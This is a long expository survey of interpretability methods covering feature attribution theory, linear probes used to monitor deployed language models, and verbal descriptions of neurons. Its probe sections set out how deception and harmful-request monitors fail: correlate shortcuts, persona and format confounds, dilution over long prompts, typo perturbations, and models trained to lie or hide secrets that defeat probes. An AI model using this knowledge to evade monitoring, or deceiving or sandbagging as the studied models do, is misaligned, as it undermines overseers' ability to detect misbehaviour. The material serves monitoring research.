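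When features interact, methods that satisfy the axioms can still give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between these points, where $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it gives $x_1$ all the credit. SHAP averages over the orders in which the features can be switched from baseline to input. Whichever feature is switched second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets one half. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

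SHAP users also have to decide what it means for a feature to be unknown. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average output over inputs that share the known values, but they approximate it by filling in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. The resulting scores can differ a lot. Suppose a model's output is the applicant's income, the data has a second column that is an exact copy of income, and this applicant's income is one unit above average. Under the original (conditional) definition, either column reveals the output, so each gets a score of 0.5. Under the approximation, called marginal, income gets 1 and the copy gets 0. The marginal scores describe the model's arithmetic better, but computing them requires running the model on rows where the two columns differ, which never occur in the data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,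 survey many choices of this kind, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and want researchers to report the assumptions with the scores.

### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a refused loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the model's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this kind of question as a hypothesis test. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the set of models for which the answer is no and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the set for which it is yes. The user sees the attribution $\Phi(f, x)$ and applies some rule $h$, which gives the probability of answering yes. Two numbers grade the rule:

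$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f, x))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f, x)).$$

The infimum is the lowest value in a set, or the limit that the values approach if there is no lowest one. Specificity is therefore the chance of a correct "no" that the user can count on whatever the model, and sensitivity is the same for a correct "yes". Someone who ignores the attribution and answers yes with probability $p$ has a specificity of $1 - p$ and a sensitivity of $p$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the attribution method is complete and linear and the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule can beat this kind of guessing:

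$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}.$$

The proof finds two models that differ exactly as the question asks but have the same attribution. With one feature, such a pair is easy to write down. Let the input be $x = 1$, and let the baseline be a distribution with mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The models are

$$f_1(x) = x^2 - x, \qquad f_0(x) = 0.6 - 0.6x.$$

Both models output 0 at $x = 1$ and average 0.6 over the baseline. With a single feature, completeness determines the score, so every complete method assigns it $-0.6$ in both models. But a small increase in $x$ raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. If a user who sees $-0.6$ answers yes with probability $p$, the answer is right with probability $p$ for $f_1$ and $1 - p$ for $f_0$. Sensitivity is then at most $p$ and specificity at most $1 - p$, and the bound follows. Seeing the output as well doesn't help the user, since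 it is the same for both models.

The same construction works for more features if we add up functions like these, one for each feature. Linearity and completeness then fix each feature's score separately.

The richness assumption allows such pairs to exist. It requires that a model's behaviour close to $x$ not dictate its behaviour further away, because the construction sets the local behaviour first and then adjusts the model elsewhere until the baseline average reaches the required value. The baseline must therefore put some weight away from $x$. Neural networks easily satisfy the assumption, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

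This theorem concerns what a user can infer from scores that have both completeness and linearity. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misstates it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

The result is also a worst case over models. The input, baseline and method are fixed while the infima are taken over every model in the class, so a single awkward pair of models can reduce the guarantee to guessing. A user with one trained network might reasonably object that training never produces such a pair. Answering this objection requires knowing how often attributions mislead on models that people might actually have.

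### How often the sign is wrong

Bilodeau and colleagues describe a family of one-feature models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, that gives a feel for this. Take $n = 2$ and keep the same input and baseline. The attribution and the slope at $x = 1$ are

$$\phi = f(1) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')] = (a - 1) - 0.6a = 0.4a - 1, \qquad f'(1) = 2a - 1.$$

The slope is positive when $a$ is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when $a$ is above 2.5. Between these values the signs disagree, and a user who lowers the feature because its score is negative, hoping to raise the output, will lower it instead. This failure is not confined to the worst case. If $a$ is drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), it falls in that range about 30 per cent of the time.

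Someone who knows that the model belongs to this family can do much better. The score determines $a$, and therefore the slope, which is $5\phi + 4$. Answering yes when the score is above $-0.8$ is always correct within the family, so the error comes from reading the sign of the score as the sign of the slope. But this rule can fail outside the family. For $0.6 - 0.6x$, the score is $-0.6$ and the slope is negative, so the rule gives the wrong answer.

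The 30 per cent is only an illustration, because real networks aren't trained by drawing $a$ from a bell curve. In experiments on real networks, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at revealing how the networks behaved. On tabular data, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example did better. On images, all the methods were near chance.

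The tabular result is what we would expect from the one-feature family. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be far away, but the question was about small changes, which local methods do measure. This can't fully explain the image results, because local methods failed there too. The networks and examples were also ordinary, so the theorem's worst case seems more relevant in practice than its proof alone would suggest.

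### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task first, then evaluating the model repeatedly to carry it out. For example, to find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, one needs to run the model again with a higher income. To answer a question about a neighbourhood of inputs, one can sample from it. If a behaviour occurs in at least 5 per cent of nearby inputs, the chance that 90 random samples all miss it is at most about 1 per cent, however complicated the model is.

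Direct evaluation should be the default for anyone who has a specific question and access to the model. But the user has to think of the question, so repeated evaluation will not reveal a flaw that nobody suspects. Also, 90 samples will usually miss a behaviour that occurs in one nearby input in 10,000.

Stating the task also settles some disputes about whether an attribution is wrong. Suppose a medical device reports a patient's true level of some substance plus a random error, and a second sensor records the error alone. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading is unrelated to the patient's health, but the model needs it to remove the error. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME among the methods that give suppressors importance. These scores would mislead a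 doctor who reads them as a list of disease markers, but not an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

Another reply is to restrict the class of models. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the theorem still applies under the obvious restriction, a limit on how fast the output can change (a Lipschitz bound). Neither function in the one-feature pair is steep, and every decision rule still fails on the pair. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) also finds misleading scores in regression models that satisfy a Lipschitz bound. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* instead proposes changing the method by replacing the function $v(S)$ with alternatives that avoid known failures.

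### When one explanation narrows down the model

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation substantially reduces the user's uncertainty about the model. This is a broader question than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, who start from a specific thing the user wants to know.

They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows. Seeing the output at $x_0$ leaves the functions with that output, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Seeing the explanation as well leaves a smaller set, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. An explanation that rules out only a few odd functions shouldn't count for much, so they compare the two sets by Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels:

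$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}}\big(s_1\, g(z_1) + \dots + s_n\, g(z_n)\big)\Big],$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are random inputs and each label $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$. By this definition, an "explanation" that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful and tells the user nothing.

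If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, with outputs between $-1$ and 1, its gradient at $x_0$ is not informative. Any function in the class can be bent in a tiny region around $x_0$ to have a given gradient there, without changing its values at the sampled points. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows limits on both its size and how fast it changes. A limit on its size alone is not enough.

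SHAP evaluates the model far beyond the neighbourhood of $x_0$, but in its marginal form the scores depend only on the model's average output and its values at points that share at least one coordinate with $x_0$. A decision tree of unlimited depth can fit any sample of points that share none, using regions small enough to avoid the points that do, and still produce the required scores. SHAP is therefore uninformative for such trees, but it is informative for trees of limited depth if the sample is large enough.

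The same negative result holds for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth. This is surprising because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such a sum exactly (up to its average). The scores are correct at $x_0$, but the trees' outputs can be almost anything at other inputs. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses, including under the European Union's AI Act, unless a developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's local stability.

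This conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the mathematics shows. An applicant may only want to know how the model arrived at one decision, and a correct breakdown of that decision has some value even if it predicts nothing about other applicants. Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the methods all probe the model at other inputs anyway, so they should be judged by what they reveal there. That reply is reasonable for an auditor, but less so for the applicant. Training also doesn't pick at random from the functions a deep tree or network could represent, and nobody knows how narrow a class of functions it produces.

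The positive results are also weak, because "informative" requires only some reduction in complexity, however small. Let $\beta$ be the limit on how fast the gradient can change. At $\beta = 0$ the function is linear, and the gradient determines all of it. The gradient still counts as informative at every finite $\beta$, but Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet identify the values of $\beta$ at which the information would be useful in practice.

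### Stable scores can still be wrong

Local stability is at least something that researchers can prove. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, study methods that remove features from the input and combine the resulting outputs, such as SHAP and LIME. Let $L$ be the model's Lipschitz bound, the fastest rate at which its output can change. For marginal SHAP with $d$ features, they prove that

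$$\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(f, x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\, L\, \|x - x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs. With 25 features and $L = 1$, moving the input by 0.01 can move the list of scores by at most 0.1. Conditional SHAP has a looser bound, with $L + 2BM$ in place of $L$. Here $B$ is the largest possible size of the output, and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the unknown features changes with the known ones.

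This is a worst-case guarantee over inputs, which the saliency methods lacked. Lin and colleagues describe it as conservative because it relies on the fastest change anywhere in the model. They found that scores were more stable in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$. But the guarantee covers only how much the scores move. Lin and colleagues note that a method that gives every feature a score of zero is perfectly stable. The model $x^2 - x$ is a less extreme example. As $x$ goes from 0.9 to 1.1, its attribution moves smoothly from $-0.69$ to $-0.49$. The score changes little, but its sign is wrong throughout because the slope is positive. Bounds of this type therefore differ from proofs that an explanation's chosen features are enough to determine the model's output.

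Lin and colleagues also bound how much the scores can change when the model changes. For marginal SHAP, the limit is $2\sqrt{d}$ times the largest difference between the two models' outputs on any input. For conditional SHAP, the difference is measured only on inputs that can actually occur. In the duplicate income column example, one model might use the first column and another the second, and they would agree on every real applicant. Marginal SHAP correctly gives them opposite scores, 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second. Conditional SHAP gives both models 0.5 and 0.5, which is stable but credits each model with using a column that it ignores.

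Exact copies are rare, but strongly correlated features are common, and ordinary retraining can shift a model's reliance from one to another. Caraker and colleagues retrained models with different random seeds, ranked the features by SHAP, and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. *Signal or noise?* reports the same problem in neural networks that classify heart recordings. The networks differed only in their seed and all classified well, but the average correlation between their attributions was just 0.52.

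Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are interchangeable, no ranking method can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. They propose averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models, which brings the rate of ranking reversals below 1 per cent and leaves interchangeable features tied. This is a sensible way to find out which features matter for a prediction task, but it is less useful to a lender who has to explain why an applicant was refused on the basis of one particular model.

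## Probes that read a correlate of the property they were trained on

Probes read a property, such as a word's part of speech or the harmfulness of a request, from a model's activations, whereas attribution methods divide the model's output among its input features. Developers now use probes to monitor deployed language models, where an error can let a dangerous request through or block a harmless one.

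### Training and scoring a probe

A researcher starts with labelled examples, runs each one through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer. A language model computes one activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher either picks one position, often the last, or averages over all of them. A linear probe turns the resulting vector $x$ into a score and a probability:

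$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x)}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p(x)$ is high for examples that have the property and low for the rest. The model doesn't change. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software for running probes on live models and includes an example with 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic. The example trains a probe on 70 per cent of the comments, uses 15 per cent to decide which version to keep and tests on the last 15 per cent. This takes about four minutes on a laptop with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

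To turn the score into a decision, someone chooses a threshold and flags everything above it. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of true cases that the probe flags. The false positive rate is the share of all other cases that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. AUC is the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, and it summarises the probe's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen other case. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every true case scores below every other case. The toxicity probes had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85.

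### Information that is present but unused

Suppose one unit in a network counts the positive words in a film review, another counts the commas, and only the first affects the network's output. A probe could read the number of commas perfectly, but deleting the comma unit would never change the output. A probe's accuracy therefore shows only that information can be decoded from the activations. To show that the network uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

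Even decodability can mislead, because a flexible probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used probes on ELMo, an early language network, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then created a control task by giving each distinct word a random label that it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

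A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Although the two were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, the second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe could learn an arbitrary list almost as well as grammar.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Under that assumption, its own method's score of 74.48 per cent on a control task would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether probes read only an activation's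 position in the chain of reasoning. Shuffling the labels among activations at the same position lowered AUC by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so the probes had read more than position.

A selective probe can still read a signal that the model doesn't use, such as the commas. This matters for explaining the model, but not necessarily for detecting a behaviour. A monitor can rely on an unused signal as long as the signal keeps accompanying the behaviour, but it becomes unreliable if the two occur together only in the training data.

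### Two labels that agree in training

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a simple game in which a probe trained to read the truth can read a correlate instead. A prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. If a researcher trains the probe only on conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are the same in every example. The probe could learn either, and its training data can't show which.

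In conversations with rivals, the truth and the required answer are always opposite, so a probe's AUCs for detecting them add up to 1. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, until it lied to rivals every time. The ally-trained probe's AUC for the truth was 0.006. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The higher score establishes only that the truth was decodable. The prompt states the secret value, so the probes may have read a leftover copy of it. The better probes also had about twice as many training examples.

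Jayabahu found the same ambiguity in Llama 3.1 8B, which had no special training and followed instructions to deceive rivals. With one wording of the instructions, two probes trained on conversations with allies were both perfect on new conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. Testing the probes only on data from the same source as their training data could not have shown which one would work on conversations with rivals.

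### Probes for lies and deception

Researchers have found similar problems in probes meant for practical use. In a popular design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, the model receives a statement of fact twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. It ignores the last five tokens of the statement so that it can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

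Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested how well a single such probe works across different kinds of deception. The original instructions gave a mean AUC of 0.689 on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies by Gemma 2 9B. They then wrote dozens of new instruction pairs, some aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The single probe that did best on a small validation sample had a mean AUC of 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

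The larger gain is partly luck, because it comes from picking the best of many probes on each dataset after seeing their scores. To check this, the researchers chose the best probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first there too 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. They also generated a dataset for each of 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the original on 12 of the 16. Specialised probes therefore help, but users can choose the right one only if they know what kind of deception to expect.

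The mean of 0.689 also includes a dataset on which the original probe did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.374. The prompts in this dataset pressure the model to lie about facts it knows. In one example, the model had to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX's software as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

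This guess fits the results of *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. As a "staunch conspiracy theorist", for instance, a model would claim that the government faked the Moon landing. On Llama 3.3 70B, most existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came with a persona, so the prompt alone was enough to identify the label. The researchers therefore repeated the test with both answers placed after the persona's prompt.

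They also built tests for particular shortcuts. In one, the instruction was to add two numbers, such as 7 + 6, and put the answer in square brackets. The probe then had to compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but correctly formatted.

| What the probe was trained on (tested on Llama 3.3 70B) | AUC, each answer after its own prompt | AUC, both answers after the persona's prompt | AUC, correct answer in the wrong format |
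|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply when asked whether it lied | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly (the new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

One could dispute whether the persona results are failures. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a plain assistant, but an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying in the ordinary sense. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on misaligned AI, objects to probes that do fire on harmless falsehoods, and reports frequent false alarms on honest sarcasm and recitation. A probe can hardly flag a persona's false statements while ignoring sarcasm and recitation. The bracket test avoids the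 dispute because it involves no persona and the sum has one right answer. AUCs far below 0.5 on that test suggest that the older probes had partly learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies dishonesty in their training data.

The new probe did well because its training data broke that link. In some examples, the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer, so the truthful answer was the disobedient one. The probe is less reliable on some personas than its average suggests. On Gemma 3 27B, when both answers followed the persona's prompt, its mean AUC over 15 personas was 0.900, but its AUC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was only 0.693. Other shortcuts probably remain. On a newer Gemma model, the probe based on asking the model whether it lied passed all the shortcut tests with AUCs of at least 0.99, but scored 0.171 on the persona test.

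### Choosing which directions a probe may use

The information that a failing probe needs is often present in the model's activations. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each of their ten datasets and tested them on the rest of the same dataset. The AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Yoo and Skapars (2026) offer an explanation for the gap in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B using role-playing scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception. Its AUC was 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

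Yoo and Skapars then split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and kept the first 100. Some of these directions might represent deception in general, and others only the style of the role-playing scenarios. An ordinary probe uses both, because both help on its training data. They searched for the components that helped most on the new dataset, but still learned the probe's weights from the role-playing data alone. With the misleading directions removed, the same training data produced a useful probe. With 13 or 14 components, the AUC rose to 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging.

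That search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a user may not have. As a substitute, a language model described each component from its highest- and lowest-scoring examples and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components reached 0.881 on insider trading, closing 78 per cent of the gap, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25 per cent. This partial remedy was tested on one model with one training dataset, and it helped least on the dataset that differed most from the training data.

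### Rare cases and strict thresholds

A probe's AUC doesn't depend on how common the true cases are, but its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, does. Suppose a probe detects 95 per cent of true cases and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others, and that 100 of a million inputs are true cases. It flags 95 of the 100, along with 9,999 of the remaining 999,900. Its precision is 95 out of 10,094, or just under 1 per cent. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

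The five missed cases may be scattered at random, or they may all be of one kind, such as requests buried in long documents. The detection rate is 95 per cent either way, even if the probe is useless for that whole class of inputs.

Detecting rare cases requires a strict threshold, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee good detection at that threshold. One minus the AUC is the average share of ordinary cases that outscore a true case. If 2 per cent of ordinary cases outscored every true case and the rest outscored none, the AUC would be 0.98, but a threshold with a 1 per cent false positive rate would catch no true cases.

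In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and looked for false reports to the user. Their best probe had an AUC of 0.979 on 37 runs with false claims and 295 without. It caught seven of the 37 at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, 21 at 2 per cent, and all of them at 5 per cent. They also measured false alarms per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 1 per cent rate per turn would produce a false alarm in about 15 per cent of honest runs of that length. The sample is small, and the probe used the activations of a different model that processed the transcripts afterwards, so the exact rates may not carry over to other agents.

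Results at strict thresholds are also easy to get wrong. The original study of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions reported a detection rate of at least 96 per cent at a 1 per cent false positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the code that set the threshold, and the corrected figure was 73.2 per cent.

Typing errors can move a probe's scores across a strict threshold. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe to detect malicious requests from Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the user's message. They then added an average of 3.3 small errors to each test message, such as a mistyped letter or a full stop in place of a question mark. These errors almost never changed the message's meaning. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but detection at a 1 per cent false positive rate fell from 97.4 to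 85.4 per cent, so the probe missed more than five times as many malicious requests.

The typing errors were a stress test rather than a sample of real messages. A typo strongly disturbs the activation at its own position, but the effect largely fades within about ten tokens. Reading the activation after a short fixed text, added to the end of the message in a side computation that the user never sees, cut the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Changing the source of the messages harmed the rankings more. When the researchers tested the probes on a dataset left out of training, the average AUC was between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe design, even without typos.

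### Probes in service

Probes remain attractive because they need very little compute. The model has already computed the activations, so a monitor only has to multiply and add. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a linear probe that reads every layer of a model with 27 billion weights. A separate classifier model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

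Probes can also learn from very few examples of a rare behaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples and found that adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones, which are usually easy to find, raised the AUC by about 0.05 on tests of spam and honesty. They warn that spam is a simple concept and that success with it does not guarantee success with unfamiliar misbehaviour.

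*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from a deployed system. Its experiments on requests for help with cyberattacks informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69 per cent of attack requests in short prompts and 99.13 per cent in long prompts, where the same kind of request came with many pages of computer code.

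Averaging the probe's scores over all tokens explains the difference between short and long prompts. Suppose each token of an attack request scores 8 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A prompt containing only a 100-token request averages 8. Adding 899,900 tokens of code lowers the average to about −0.999, almost the same as for code alone. An overall miss rate could easily hide this failure. If one attack in 100 came in a long prompt, the probe would miss 14.5 per cent of all attacks, less than one percentage point above its miss rate for short prompts, even though it would miss nearly every attack in a long prompt.

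Taking the highest-scoring token instead of the average avoids the dilution, but a long harmless prompt offers many chances for one token to score high by accident. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.03 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.23 per cent of long harmless prompts, but it missed 26 per cent of attacks that emerged gradually over a conversation. These figures come from prepared test sets, so they don't show how often the probes are right in live use.

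Broader training data had a similar effect. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token missed 88 per cent of long attacks when trained only on short prompts and 1.3 per cent when trained on long ones too, at 22 times the training cost. But more variety doesn't always help. When Cooney and colleagues trained a deception probe on more varied data, its median balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Variety probably helps when it breaks a correlation the probe relied on, as adding long prompts and orders to answer wrongly did. To choose such data, a developer has to know or guess what that correlation is.

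Cooney and colleagues also tested lie detectors on 31 open models that they had prompted to lie, and detection tended to improve as the models became more capable. They then trained models to keep a secret, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. These models fall just outside the non-adversarial setting, because they were given something to hide, though nobody trained them against the probes. The median balanced accuracy of the honest-and-dishonest-instructions probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, close to guessing, while its AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe could still partly rank lies above honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated them well. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful as one tool among several in an audit.

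Kramár and colleagues likewise don't rely on the probe alone. They set its threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are so rare. In their best arrangement, the probe's score settles the clear cases, and the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, go to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either one alone, though the margins of error were wide. Low precision matters less with a second classifier, which in the example of a million inputs could check the 10,094 flagged ones and discard most of the false alarms. It can't recover attacks that the probe confidently scores low, because they never reach it.

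## Verbal descriptions that fit the examples they were drawn from

A verbal description is a phrase, such as "song titles", for what one unit of a model stands for. The unit may be a neuron, which is a single number in an activation vector, or a feature, which a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations. The researcher starts with the unit and looks for its meaning, whereas with a probe the researcher starts with a chosen property and looks for it in the activations.

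### Writing and scoring a description

To describe a unit, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and keep the passages that activate the unit most strongly. A person or a language model then writes down what these passages have in common. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 wrote each description after seeing five top excerpts of 64 tokens. GPT-4 was then given only the description and predicted the neuron's activation, on a scale from 0 to 10, for every token in a set of test excerpts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

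*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, an audit by Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), reports that the test set had ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Later work added tests that need less compute. In detection, a language model uses the description to decide which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description.

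### Right about the top 1 per cent

Suppose a unit activates on 10,000 excerpts out of a million. It activates on quoted phrases of all kinds, but most strongly on song titles. The 100 excerpts that activate it most strongly all contain a song title, but only 900 of the other 9,900 do. The remaining 9,000 contain some other quotation. Anyone who reads only the top 100 will describe the unit as activating on song titles, which is wrong for about 91 per cent of the other excerpts.

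A test on the top five excerpts and five random ones will rarely expose the mistake. The top five all contain song titles, as predicted. Each random excerpt has a 99 per cent chance of not activating the unit, so in about 95 per cent of tests ($0.99^5$) none of the five activates it, and the description gets a near-perfect score.

Weak activations may matter less individually, but together they can supply most of a unit's total activation. If the average strength is 8 in the top 100 excerpts and 2 in the others, the others supply 96 per cent of the total.

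Some newer pipelines sample the whole range of activation strengths. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) draws five test passages from each of four equally wide bands and adds near misses that fall just short of the threshold. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses quantile bins, which each hold the same number of documents, both to write the descriptions and to test them. The choice of bins affects how well a description appears to fit. If the top 100 excerpts fill the highest of the four bands and song titles are equally common in the other three, "song titles" fits about 32 per cent of the activating test passages. With quantile bins it fits 10 per cent, which is the true figure.

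*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature description that was too broad. The existing label was "third-person singular verbs", but new texts written to match it did not activate the feature. The actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

### One neuron, three meanings

A description can also depend on the dataset the examples came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

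Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences had scored highest on a neuron, had scored highest on a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mix of all 768 neurons) or had been drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the random draws. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

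The result for random directions is more worrying, because nobody expects an arbitrary mix of neurons to stand for a single concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction within one dataset therefore tend to be close together, and so similar, whatever the direction means. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

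Some meanings did hold across datasets. Within any single dataset, the researchers found that 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. The trend held in all four datasets for 1.9 per cent of pairs, which is still far above chance. But the top ten sentences from one dataset can't show whether a neuron's meaning will hold in others. The annotated sample was small and came from one layer of one model, so the percentages may not carry over to other models, but the advice to test a description on several datasets doesn't depend on them.

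### Missed and wrong predictions

Two years later, Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions against new sentences. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (the top 0.6 per cent) whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that the description covered and put them into sentences. The neurons activated on 64 per cent of these (the precision). The researchers also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neurons, and the descriptions covered 50 per cent of them (the recall). A neuron described as "days of the week" failed to activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

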